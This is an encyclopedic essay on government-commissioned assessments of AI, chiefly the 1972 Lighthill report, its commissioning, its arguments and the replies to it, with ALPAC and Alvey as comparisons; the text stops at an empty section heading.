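# Government-commissioned assessments of AI and their effect on the field, from the Lighthill report to frontier AI risk assessments

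## What is a government-commissioned assessment of AI, and how can one change a field?

A government-commissioned assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a judgement on the technology, or on the people who study it, that a minister, a department or a public funding body has ordered. The sponsor usually wants advice on a decision, such as whether to keep funding a line of research, how much to invest in an industry, or whether a new system is safe to release. It asks a scientist, a committee or, in recent years, a permanent team of testers. British governments and funding bodies have commissioned such assessments repeatedly since the early 1970s. American agencies did so a few years earlier for one branch of AI, machine translation.

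These assessments fall into three kinds, according to what the sponsor wants to know.

A *field review* is an official judgement on whether a research field deserves support. The best-known British case is the survey of AI that the mathematician James Lighthill finished in 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of British university science. Applications for AI grants were piling up, and the council's chairman wanted an independent view from someone outside the field. The survey was published with replies from other scientists in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill was harsh about much of the field, but he presented the survey as the impression AI makes on a lay person after two months of reading and asking around. The American AI researcher John McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that its purpose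 was to help the council decide on requests for money.

An *investment review* is an official proposal for how much to spend on a technology and on what. A government that orders one has more or less decided that the technology is worth having. The Alvey committee, which the British government set up in 1982 at the request of the information technology industry, proposed about £350 million of collaborative research over five years, including work on AI. In April 1983, ministers said they were ready to pay around £200 million of that, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament.

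A *risk assessment* is an official judgement of what harm AI systems could do and how likely it is. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does much of this work by testing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build and fund most of these models, so a government that dislikes the results has no grant to withdraw and must rely on persuasion, publicity or law.

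The oldest assessment below is *Language and Machines* (1966), by the US Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). It was effectively a review of machine translation research, written for the agencies funding that research.

- 1966: ALPAC advises American agencies against further spending on machine translation (field review).
- 1973: the SRC publishes Lighthill's survey with the replies to it (field review).
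- 1982: the Alvey committee reports. The research programme that follows runs from 1983 to 1988 (investment review).
- 2017: Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti deliver a review of Britain's AI industry to the government (investment review).
- 2023: the British government sets up the AI Safety Institute, which becomes the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (risk assessment).
- 2026: a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publishes the second International AI Safety Report (risk assessment).

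### How Britain paid for university research in the 1970s

One research council's opinion of AI mattered so much because of how Britain funded university science. Public money came by two routes, an arrangement called dual support. The University Grants Committee gave each university a block grant to spend as it saw fit, and the research councils gave grants for particular projects, for which scientists competed. *What future for dual support?* (Adams and Bekhradnia, 2004) points out that nobody ever formally defined this system. It grew up by custom from the First World War onwards and took its modern form after the research councils expanded in the mid-1960s. The block grant paid salaries and supported early, speculative work, but a scientist whose idea needed substantial money had to find an outside sponsor.

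AI reached that point early. A lecturer could think about machine intelligence on the block grant, but building and testing programs required assistants and a large computer. Edinburgh and Sussex were the country's two main centres for AI. The Edinburgh group was pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used, and it had to convince the SRC to fund one.

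The SRC, for which Lighthill was writing, decided for itself which research to fund. Under the UK Parliament's *Science and Technology Act 1965* (1965), the Secretary of State paid the research councils' expenses out of money from Parliament and could direct how they spent it, but in practice ministers kept out. Margaret Thatcher (1971), then Secretary of State for Education and Science, told the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology that her department did not interfere with the councils' judgement of what work to pursue, and that as far as she was aware nobody had ever used the power of direction. At least two thirds of the SRC's members were appointed for their qualifications in science or technology. The SRC had four specialist boards, and AI was funded from the Engineering Board's budget for computing science.

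They also controlled a large share of the money. The forecast for 1975–76 in Hansard (1975) gave the SRC £83.3 million out of £145.2 million for all the research councils, the Natural History Museum and the Royal Society together, or 57 per cent. (Much of this went on observatories, space research and Britain's part in CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, so the slice left for computing was far thinner than the total suggests.)

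Meanwhile, the science budget was growing more slowly. According to the memorandum that Thatcher gave the same committee, it grew by a little over 4 per cent after inflation in 1971–72, compared with about 12 per cent five years earlier. In 1970 the SRC announced a policy of "selectivity and concentration", under which it would favour a limited number of university departments and shift support away from the rest. A year later Bernard Dixon complained in *Research cash*, a column in *The Spectator*, that the SRC's grant committees consisted entirely of currently successful scientists and that applicants could not appeal to a wider scientific forum. By February 1975 the planning guideline for the SRC was growth of 0.7 per cent a year, against 3.5 per cent for the other four councils. With so little growth, the money for a new computer for Edinburgh would have come more or less directly out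 of other research.

Some researchers found funding outside the SRC. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, recounts how the psychologist Richard Gregory left Edinburgh in 1970 with Medical Research Council funding for a laboratory in Bristol, while his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins held a research professorship from the Royal Society. But both were interested in the brain, which gave them a claim on funders that had no particular reason to pay for a robot. Most researchers whose subject was the machine itself had few other options if the SRC refused them.

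According to *Our history* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the council became the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC) in 1981, the government split SERC by discipline in 1994, and UKRI has brought the research councils together in one body since 2018.

### Money, problems and credibility

An assessment can change how much money a field gets, which problems its researchers choose, and how far other people believe in it.

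Funding figures need careful reading, even though funding seems the easiest of these effects to measure. ALPAC put American government spending on machine translation and related subjects at some $20 million over ten years, a figure that people have repeated ever since. Hutchins (1996) estimated from the committee's own appendix that machine translation research in the United States had probably received nearer $12–13 million, since the total also covered conferences, work abroad and, in all likelihood, a good deal of computer equipment. When British ministers accepted the Alvey proposals, they said that the £200 million would add nothing to the departments' existing allocations over the planning period. AI researchers gained, but mostly because the government moved money around rather than spending more.

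An assessment can change which problems researchers work on even when total funding stays the same. The American committee advised against machine translation but urged agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres. This gave researchers who used computers to study grammar a fairly clear reason to describe their work as linguistics.

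Credibility is harder to measure, and several groups judge it: other scientists, who referee grant applications and decide whom to hire; ministers; and firms deciding whether to invest. For years after 1966, Hutchins writes, an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". The overview that accompanies an online copy of Lighthill and colleagues likewise blames Lighthill for a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. A council can't restore a field's reputation as it can a grant, by a decision at its next meeting, and a young scientist choosing a subject will probably consider both.

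An *AI winter* is a period when both funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. The Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence's *AI Winter* (2021) traces the term to the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where two prominent researchers, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, used it for a slump they expected. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published a panel from that meeting as *The Dark Ages of AI*, which discussed the worry that expectations had risen too high and would end in disaster. Because the term came after the Lighthill report, it applies to Britain in the 1970s only in hindsight.

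The encyclopedia entry also gives Canadian AI researcher Daniel Crevier's account of how an AI winter spreads. Cynicism starts among AI researchers, passes to the press, and reaches funding bodies last. Official assessments are not part of that sequence. If Crevier is right, a hostile report may do little more than bring existing doubts to funders.

### Testing for influence

Measuring an assessment's influence requires estimating what would have happened without it. This is difficult because sponsors do not order assessments at random. A funding body tends to ask for a field review when it already has doubts, and a government tends to ask for an investment review when it already wants to invest. Cuts would therefore be likely after a field review, and spending after an investment review, even if nobody read either one.

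Sponsors of machine translation in the United States had already been losing faith and trimming budgets for four or five years when ALPAC's report appeared, according to Nelson (1967), who covered it for the journal *Science* soon after publication. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received nothing after 1963. Hutchins holds that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, which gives some support to the claim that it killed machine translation in the country. But work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

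So machine translation would very likely have shrunk anyway, and the report had much less influence than the simple story claims. But it plausibly made the decline more lasting. Officials who might have returned to the field after a few years now had a National Academy of Sciences report advising against it, and as late as 1984 researchers held a conference panel on whether "another ALPAC" might happen to them.

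Evidence for this test includes dates, officials' letters and minutes explaining a decision, and how the same field fared in countries where nobody ordered a report. It also matters whether the sponsor hinted at the answer in advance. The historian Jon Agar (2020) argues in *What is science for?* that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The stronger such a steer, the less a report can have changed its sponsor's opinion, because it records more of what the sponsor already thought.

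### Testing for accuracy

An assessment's accuracy can be judged only if it makes claims that later events could prove wrong, ideally with dates. Much of what assessors write can't be checked this way. Whether AI is a coherent field, for instance, is a matter of judgement that no later event settles. Checkable claims should be compared both with what happened and with what other informed people were forecasting at the time. The second comparison is easy to forget, but without it an assessor gets full credit for predicting what everyone already expected.

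ALPAC claimed that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, disagreed and told Nelson that "freely usable machine translation will be available within 4 to 5 years", perhaps sooner. No such general-purpose translator had arrived by about 1972, the end of that period, so ALPAC's view of the timing was more accurate than his.

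The committee deserves less credit than that suggests. Scepticism was already common inside the field, and the committee could quote Victor Yngve, head of the machine translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that the output was useless without human editing and probably uneconomical with it. The phrase "immediate prospect" also gave no date, so the committee's forecast was harder to prove wrong than Macdonald's, which named a number of years.

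Whether machine translation worked also depends on what counts as useful. The committee wanted useful text without human editing, and found the machine output slow and painful to read. Yet 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had been regularly using unedited translations from Russian for two years. An official there told Nelson that the scientists were satisfied, chiefly because they got the machine translations much sooner than human ones. If "useful" means good enough for those readers, the committee was partly wrong when it published its report.

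Risk assessments are also hard to check because many of their claims are about probability. If testers put the chance of an accident at one in twenty and it does not happen, that outcome alone does not show whether the estimate was accurate. Checking that takes many forecasts made at the same odds, to see whether about one in twenty of the accidents occurs.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

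Both tests get harder when people act on a forecast, because the forecast is then among the causes of the outcome.

A *self-fulfilling* forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. Suppose a committee tells a ministry that computers will not understand speech within ten years. The ministry cancels its speech grants, the best students go into other subjects, and the laboratories close. Ten years later, computers still cannot understand speech. The committee seems to have been right, but nobody can tell from this whether the problem was too hard or people had stopped working on it.

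A *self-defeating* forecast helps to prevent what it predicts. Suppose a government laboratory tests a new AI model and warns that within a year amateurs will be using it to break into hospital computers. The model's developer delays the release and adds safeguards, the hospitals repair their software, and the year passes without a break-in. A newspaper then accuses the laboratory of scaremongering, though the warning may have been sound when the laboratory gave it.

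The accuracy of an influential assessment is therefore hard to judge, so it makes sense to establish how much influence it had first. If a report changed little, its forecasts can be compared directly with events. If it changed a lot, the fair test is whether it was right about what would have happened had funding continued or had nobody taken precautions. Assessors seldom write that condition down, so it usually has to be inferred.

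The best evidence then comes from places the assessment did not influence. In the speech example, that means a country whose ministry never heard of the committee and continued its funding. In the hospital example, it means hospitals that ignored the warning and left their software unchanged, provided they could get a model as capable as the one the laboratory tested. There is a little evidence of this kind for American machine translation. In 1978 the German engineering company Siemens paid to revive the project at Texas, so one sponsor outside the American government evidently still thought the work worth doing.

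## Who commissioned the Lighthill report, and how independent was it?

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, commissioned the Lighthill report in September 1971. Lighthill writes in his introduction that the council already had specialist reports, some on the practical uses of AI and others on what AI might add to neurobiology, as well as many recommendations on individual grants. It had no general view of the field, and grant applications were coming from several disciplines. Sussex and Edinburgh both wanted expensive American computers. Edinburgh was the more awkward case because members of its AI department had begun to quarrel.

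### Edinburgh before the report

Donald Michie started the Edinburgh group in 1963, in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. He was then Reader in Surgical Science, according to the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh*, but he had worked with the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park and had come to believe that people could build machines that think and learn. One of his first such machines, MENACE, learned to play noughts and crosses. He had no access to a digital computer, so he built it from matchboxes, one for each state of the game.

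The group grew quickly. It became the Experimental Programming Unit in 1965 and the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception a year later, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). A large SRC grant, which Michie held jointly with Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, paid for the new department. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins moved from Cambridge to join him. By then Edinburgh was one of the few places in the world doing AI research, along with Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon. Its researchers designed POP-2, a programming language that British AI researchers relied on for years, and built a robot called Freddy between 1969 and 1971.

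Of the three grant-holders, Michie wanted to find the design principles of intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models of how people see, remember and understand. These differences might have been manageable if Gregory had stayed. He chaired the department and did most of the routine administration. According to Bushell, the others quarrelled over who should take it on when he left for Bristol in 1970. They also competed for computer time, and the conflict became serious enough that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department.

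Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who thought that the department's concentration of talent, publicity and light teaching load had all bred hostility in other university departments where people taught a great deal. By 1971 the SRC was considering a request for a costly machine from a department that had lost one of its three founders and might soon lose a second.

### Flowers's letter

Flowers wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971, asking for an assessment of AI that would cover "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs" (quoted in Harper and Powell, 2009, *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill FRS*). He told Lighthill that such a review would be invaluable in forming policy for a very complex field.

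By the early 1970s, Bushell writes, the council was already concerned that British AI research was not delivering the promised results. Flowers had asked about the practitioners as well as the subject, so Lighthill's job was partly to assess the researchers, most of whom worked at two universities. Lighthill does not mention this in the published introduction, where he offers no more than a lay person's impression.

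### Why Lighthill?

Lighthill was one of the world's most distinguished applied mathematicians. He became a professor at Manchester at 26, and in 1959 he became director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a government laboratory with a staff of 8,000, where he critically read every report it issued. Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge when Flowers wrote to him. He had never worked on AI, and he had recently taken up biology, studying blood flow and how fish swim, so he fitted the council's wish for an outsider who had worked across mathematics, engineering and the life sciences.

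The two men very probably knew each other already. *FLOWERS, Brian Hilton*, the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Flowers's papers, records that he returned to university life as a professor at Manchester in 1958, and Lighthill held his chair there until 1959.

Lighthill also had settled and openly held opinions about what made research good. Agar argues that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research is tightly coupled to solving practical problems. For example, his 1952 paper founded aeroacoustics, the study of the sound that moving air makes. He held it back for sixteen months to rewrite it so that jet engine designers would understand it. In the 1960s he told fellow mathematicians that a successful school of applied mathematics needed some members in close contact with places where people used the work. He founded a professional body, the Institute of Mathematics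 and its Applications, largely because he thought the existing societies neglected his kind of mathematics.

He had applied this standard to a national programme before. In 1966 the UK Atomic Energy Authority asked a panel to review the work on fusion power at its Culham Laboratory. Lighthill and one other member, Frank Jones of the electronics company Mullard, disagreed with the panel and wrote a minority report against the programme. Fusion research in the 1960s was expensive, was very far from practical use, and rested on the hope that general understanding would eventually prove useful. A supporter of robot research who knew about Culham would have had good reason to worry when Flowers picked Lighthill.

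### Thirty-nine days

Lighthill wrote to AI groups at four universities and to a wider circle of scientists. Agar found the list of outside contacts in Lighthill's papers and names thirteen of them. Four are computer scientists, and the other nine worked in neurobiology, psychology, speech, linguistics and neighbouring subjects. This mix fits Lighthill's eventual preference for AI that helps to explain the brain, but it does not prove that the list led to that preference.

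Lighthill also went to Edinburgh and questioned the researchers himself. Alan Cook, a professor who was about to leave Edinburgh for a chair at Cambridge, briefed him too. Agar suspects that Cook was particularly frank because he was leaving. Michie came away from the visit with the grievance that Lighthill had not asked to see the robot. This grievance is hard to dismiss, since Lighthill went on to write at length about the futility of building robots.

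Lighthill sent Flowers the report on 23 March 1972. A later estimate put his expenses at £491.40, for thirty-nine whole days at £12.60 (twelve guineas) a day. That roughly matches the "two months" given in the published introduction, but he spread the work over six months. In the same period he joined the board of the Post Office part-time and chaired the Royal Society committee that was responding to the Rothschild report, a government paper on how to organise state-funded research. Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been hasty and distracted.

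Michie's most serious complaint, made in the reply that the SRC printed with the report, was that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Nils Nilsson. Lighthill's introduction acknowledges all three in a list of 51 people, but Michie said they were there only because Lighthill had read their work. The United States had started the field and, by Michie's estimate, was still spending at least twenty times as much on it as Britain.

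Michie seems to be right on the facts. Lighthill's wording is loose enough to cover both cases, since he thanks people for "published work" as well as for letters and conversations, and everyone Agar names from the external list was working in Britain. Lighthill could easily have written to Stanford. He had a second chance after handing in the report. That year, researchers from MIT, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and a mathematical institute in Novosibirsk met the Edinburgh groups at Firbush Point on Loch Tay, and the meeting's June 1972 newsletter reprinted a letter from Lighthill, who was still revising his text in July. Nilsson and ten colleagues wrote to Flowers in May 1973, when the report was already out.

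The omission affected Lighthill's framing of the field more than his facts. He could learn what American programs did by reading about them, but he was less likely to learn from papers why their designers thought the work worth doing, because researchers seldom argue for that in a technical article. In his review of the report, McCarthy noted that Lighthill named many authors without citing a single specific paper. In a draft of that review, which survives in the Stanford AI laboratory's old computer files at SAILDART (1973), McCarthy also wrote that the British submissions had been explicit about a conception of AI that the survey left out. If so, British researchers had already told Lighthill why they thought the work worth doing, and wider consultation might not have helped much.

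### Between delivery and publication

The report took more than a year to reach print. Flowers wrote to Lighthill on 20 April 1972, four weeks after Lighthill had submitted it. Agar lists the members of a small group that Flowers was to chair: Lighthill himself, the psychologists Donald Broadbent and Stuart Sutherland, the computer scientists Roger Needham and Tony Brooker, and Giles Brindley of the Institute of Psychiatry in London.

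The exercise looks least independent in the membership of the group Lighthill was to join. It was led by the man who had asked him for an outside opinion, and it included nobody from Edinburgh. Of the five other scientists in the group, all but Brindley are named in the report's acknowledgements, so they had already had some hand in it.

The council had other advice, some of it friendlier to machine intelligence. In 1972 it published a review of computing science, with an appendix in which a panel on long-range research treated machine intelligence as a priority. Among other topics, the panel wanted to support the use of the robot as an analytical tool, more or less the activity that Lighthill found hardest to justify. But it also criticized Edinburgh's postgraduate course, the only one in the country, for relying too heavily on conventional mathematics and logic and missing the essence of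 the subject as Americans understood it. Longuet-Higgins thought the panel's case was feeble. In his comment on Lighthill, he complained that it had grouped unlike subjects together only because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought.

Lighthill's text originally included comments on particular British groups, but these were removed over the same months, before publication. The cut was no doubt kind to the people concerned, and perhaps a precaution, but it made the report harder to answer. In his published reply, Michie had to ask whether the criticism of robot-building applied to British robotics and, if it did, why Lighthill had not plainly said so.

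Michie had seen enough to be alarmed well before then. By August 1972 he had written a long unpublished critique and obtained the first thirty-five pages of Flowers's submission to the council. A correspondent who signed himself "J" had passed the pages on from Freddy Lines. Agar presumes this was Alfred Lines, who, like Lighthill, had worked at Farnborough.

In September the council held a weekend meeting on AI at Swansea, with a draft of the report among the papers. In April 1973 it published the report as a "paper symposium" with four commentaries: a long one by Sutherland and shorter ones by Needham, Longuet-Higgins and Michie. Lighthill had drawn on all four men for the survey, and Sutherland and Needham were on the list for Flowers's group. Even so, Sutherland defended much of the work that Lighthill had attacked. But only Michie spoke for robotics, and the council gave him a few pages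 at the end.

### How far did the council steer him?

Agar argues from the letters in Lighthill's papers that the SRC gave him a preliminary steer. Bushell calls the steer quite a strong one and connects it with worry about the cost of the American computers. If they are right, Lighthill knew roughly what the council expected him to find, but the evidence mostly suggests that this didn't change what he wrote.

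Lighthill's conclusions were predictable from his record. He thought work on automation had a practical problem to solve and work on the brain could be tested against experimental data, but general work on robots had neither a practical problem nor data to test it against. He had been judging mathematics by much the same test for twenty years.

The report's framework doesn't seem to have come from the council either. Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system and a doubtful "bridge" between them. In a study of British computing that the SRC published in 1965, Michie had drawn almost the same division as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. The resemblance is so close that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his framework from Michie's, directly or at second hand.

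Lighthill stood by his 1972 conclusions for the next fourteen years. In November 1982, when a later chairman of the council sent him a new and more favourable review of AI, he wrote back to defend his report, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed very much as he had forecast. This suggests that he believed what he wrote and was not merely obliging Flowers.

So the steer probably did little to the verdict, and the choice of Lighthill did a great deal. Flowers could have asked someone who thought that general theories of intelligence were worth pursuing for their own sake, and he would have got a different report from an equally honest author. In that limited sense the SRC did shape the outcome, whether or not Flowers meant it to. (He may just have wanted the cleverest person he knew who had no stake in the matter.)

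There was also pressure from within the University of Edinburgh, which arguments about the council tend to miss. In his 1982 letter Lighthill blamed the difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. He added, with evident satisfaction, that his report had allowed the university to carry on with its main work in AI while Michie "moved to the sidelines", and that Michael Swann, the university's head at the time, had seen it the same way. Swann is among the people Lighthill thanked in 1972. Lighthill was justifying himself ten years later, so his account needs some discounting, but it suggests that he had taken a side in Edinburgh's quarrel and that some of the people who wanted Michie reined in were Michie's own colleagues.

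## What did the Lighthill report claim, and was it right?

Lighthill claimed that AI consisted of two respectable subjects with an unsuccessful one between them. He was mostly right about what programs could do in 1972, and right that nobody would build a general learning machine before 2000. His argument that research on intelligence in general had no purpose of its own was much less convincing, and it was the one that mattered most to researchers seeking SRC funding.

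Lighthill gave no summary because he thought a report of this kind was valuable only to people who read all of it. Readers have to piece the argument together themselves, with some help from the four replies that the SRC printed alongside the report in Lighthill and colleagues.

### Categories A, B and C

Category A is advanced automation, which aims to replace people with machines for a particular purpose, such as reading handwriting, recognising speech, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. Lighthill wanted to judge it like any other engineering, by whether it did the job better than ordinary methods. Category C is the use of computers to study the central nervous system, for example by modelling memory or part of the brain and comparing the model with experimental data. He approved of both aims and thought both had made fair progress, though much less than people had hoped.

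Categories A and C share some vocabulary, such as "pattern recognition" and "learning". Lighthill doubted that they shared many problems, since the best way to make a machine do something useful need not resemble how the brain does it. He thought category A belonged with control engineering and category C with biology, so AI was a single field only if something else connected them.

His only candidate was category B, where the letter stands for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" in an odd sense, for any device that mimics human abilities without replacing people in useful work. A chess program was therefore a robot, but a machine that packed parcels belonged in category A. From there the argument runs:

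1. Categories A and C have clear aims, and the aims are different.
2. Category B has no such aim, so the case for it rests on what it supplies to A and C.
3. It has supplied little, and its attempts at general-purpose programs have failed.
4. So nothing joins A to C, and AI is not one field.

Most of Lighthill's critics attacked the idea that category B had no aim of its own. Sutherland said that the B should stand for basic research into what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour and what principles they follow. He argued that Lighthill had given no reason why this was not worth doing. McCarthy wrote in 1974 that the three categories left out what should be AI's main scientific activity. He thought that the process of solving a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. For example, chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or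 transistors. If so, people can study the process without studying either brains or products.

Michie replied with an analogy to aeronautics, a field Lighthill knew from running an aircraft research establishment. The bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, which are equipment for testing aerodynamic theory. Robots, he argued, were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence, though he admitted that this theory was at a primitive stage.

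I find that answer persuasive about the aim of category B, but it does little to defend its results, since a subject can have a good aim and still make no progress. Needham, who largely agreed with Lighthill, asked the more awkward question of whether there were any general principles to find. His example was heuristics, rules of thumb that usually save searching, such as looking for a letter from the SRC in the file marked SRC, or going to London first to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. Both rules rely on knowledge of filing or railways, and Needham doubted that much could be said about such rules in general. He acknowledged one exception, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about when a search guided by estimates will still find the shortest route.

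Needham also thought that AI researchers took credit for other people's ideas. Sutherland had presented it as a recent insight that a program can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Needham had come across this idea sixteen years earlier, in computer work on language, and it was not new then.

Longuet-Higgins took a position between them. He agreed with Lighthill that AI's main scientific value was what it could reveal about human thought, but he thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He proposed the name "cognitive science" for the mathematics, linguistics, psychology and physiology that bear on thought and perception. By the end of the 1970s, cognitive science had its own journal and society. Lighthill had expected biology and psychology to absorb category C, so the rise of a new discipline that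 combined both with computing showed he was partly wrong.

### Programs that know a lot about a little

Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when their designers had built in a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, an American program that works out the structure of a chemical compound using data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. DENDRAL lists the possible structures in order of plausibility. Its designers had carefully studied how different structures produce different spectra. Programs with more general methods, in problem solving, theorem proving and information retrieval, had all disappointed.

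He also pointed out that conventional engineers often did better without AI. Smith's Aviation had used classical control methods to build a system for landing large aircraft, and the authorities had certified it only after evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million times. McCarthy answered that such an aircraft has radio signals that give its exact position and a straight, cleared runway. He said that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI, which was not nearly ready for the task. The example suggests that conventional engineering works better where engineers can control the surroundings, and that many other settings need a different approach.

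Lighthill then drew a conclusion that doesn't follow. He argued that if a program works because people have given it their knowledge, the intelligence in it is human, and the computer contributes only speed and reliability. His example was chess programs, which look a few moves ahead and then score the position with a formula that people have constructed. Sutherland thought this beside the point, because category B existed partly to study how to express knowledge so that a machine can use it. McCarthy added that Lighthill was wrong about chess. Programs usually lost because they had never examined the right line of play, and much less often because they misjudged the position at the end of it. The first chess programmers had made the same mistake until experiments corrected it.

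Events in the 1980s supported Lighthill's claim about the need for knowledge. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, reviewed the report claim by claim and found that AI's commercial successes were expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's rules about a narrow subject. The computer company DEC used one called XCON to configure its machines. XCON had taken nearly ten years to develop and, with a companion program, was approaching 20,000 to 30,000 rules.

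In the same issue, Michie's *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) discussed where an expert system's knowledge comes from. Many companies had built expert systems by interviewing experts, with disappointing results, because skilled people often cannot describe what they do. Michie borrowed an example from a psychology textbook. A trained typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds, but needs several minutes to write the letters in the right places on a diagram of a blank keyboard, and makes mistakes. Giving a program records of the expert's decisions and letting it infer the rules worked better. A system for Siemens had more than 30,000 rules, and Michie said that nobody could feasibly have built it from interviews.

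Lighthill was right that a useful program needs a lot of knowledge. But he assumed that people would have to enter it by hand, and this assumption distorted his long-term judgements more than any other.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one general cause of disappointment, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows very fast as a problem gets larger.

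Suppose a program stores 20 facts, and answering a question takes some combination of them, but nothing indicates which. Each fact is either in the combination or out of it, so there are 2²⁰ subsets to try, or about a million, which a computer can manage. With 300 facts there are 2³⁰⁰ subsets, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰). Since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more facts in the same time. That is why Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion cancelled out most of the benefit of better hardware.

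Chess is somewhat easier. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four by each side, means examining 35⁸ lines of play, or about 2.3 × 10¹². A computer examining a thousand lines a second would need about seventy years. Most of this work is unnecessary, because once a program finds one reply that makes a move worse than another it has already considered, it can drop the move without examining the other replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. Ideally, if the program always tries the best moves first, only about 3 million lines are left (2 × 35⁴ − 1), and the same computer finds the same answer in fifty minutes.

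Pruning roughly doubles how far ahead a program can search, but the work still grows exponentially. Each further move of look-ahead multiplies the work by about six on average, instead of 35.

McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had recognised the problem of combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill used the word to mean stored human knowledge. McCarthy conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving. Sutherland thought AI would be a dull subject if computers could become intelligent through enormous random searches.

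Lighthill and Sutherland disagreed mainly over whether heuristics could ever cope with a large store of knowledge. Lighthill doubted it. Sutherland called this doubt almost an act of faith, because nobody could yet know how far or how soon such systems would develop. Sutherland was right on the logic. The numbers above show that trying every possibility is hopeless, but not that there is no good way to choose which ones to try. People know far more than 300 facts and can still answer questions.

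Even Lam, who sympathized with Lighthill, thought the report had underestimated how much computation stored knowledge and clever shortcuts could save. But Lam did not credit AI with all of these savings. He thought alpha-beta pruning was surely not part of AI, whereas Michie had listed it among the field's achievements in 1973. If Lam is right, progress in computer chess is hardly evidence against Lighthill, though it does count against him if Michie is right.

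Lam also linked the explosion to the mathematical theory of computation, in which the time needed to solve some problems grows exponentially with their size. This theory is mostly about worst cases, which a practical program may seldom meet. A well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The P versus NP question, which asks whether such problems have fast algorithms, remains open.

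### Robots

Lighthill was harshest about machines that combined a camera with a mechanical hand. They needed a lot of computer time to distinguish everyday objects of quite different shapes, even against a plain background, and the engineering needed to match an octopus's coordination had proved "repellingly formidable". He wrote that reports from every centre in the world were disenchanting.

Sutherland had a different impression of MIT, which he considered the most important AI laboratory, and he thought the difficulty of machine vision was a discovery. Until researchers gave machines raw pictures of the real world, nobody had appreciated how messy such pictures were, or how much work people had been doing when they tidied up the data first. In a picture of a box, some edges will be missing and some lines will be shadows. A program that goes in fixed stages from dots to lines to surfaces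 fails on such a picture. To succeed, a program has to use information about solid objects to go back and look for missing edges. Lighthill judged robots against what their builders had promised, while Sutherland judged them against what people had known about vision twenty years before. Both comparisons are fair, but Sutherland's is the better guide to whether research is worth funding.

Lighthill also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, though he called the idea highly uncertain. His evidence was that robots operated in something like a child's world of playing games and stacking bricks. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

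Michie at first complained that Lighthill had not asked to see the Edinburgh robot. In 1990 he wrote instead that Lighthill had asked to see it, but did not want anyone to operate it or the project leaders to explain it. In either version, Lighthill does not seem to have watched the robot work.

Sutherland defended category B but thought Britain had little first-class basic research in it. He thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million on it immediately would not be profitable. He wanted the SRC to send good young researchers to America, buy a compatible computer, and support anyone of real ability for five to seven years. The council could therefore accept nearly everything he said about category B and still have grounds for refusing Edinburgh a large grant. Michie strongly disagreed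 with him about the state of British AI.

### Winograd's program

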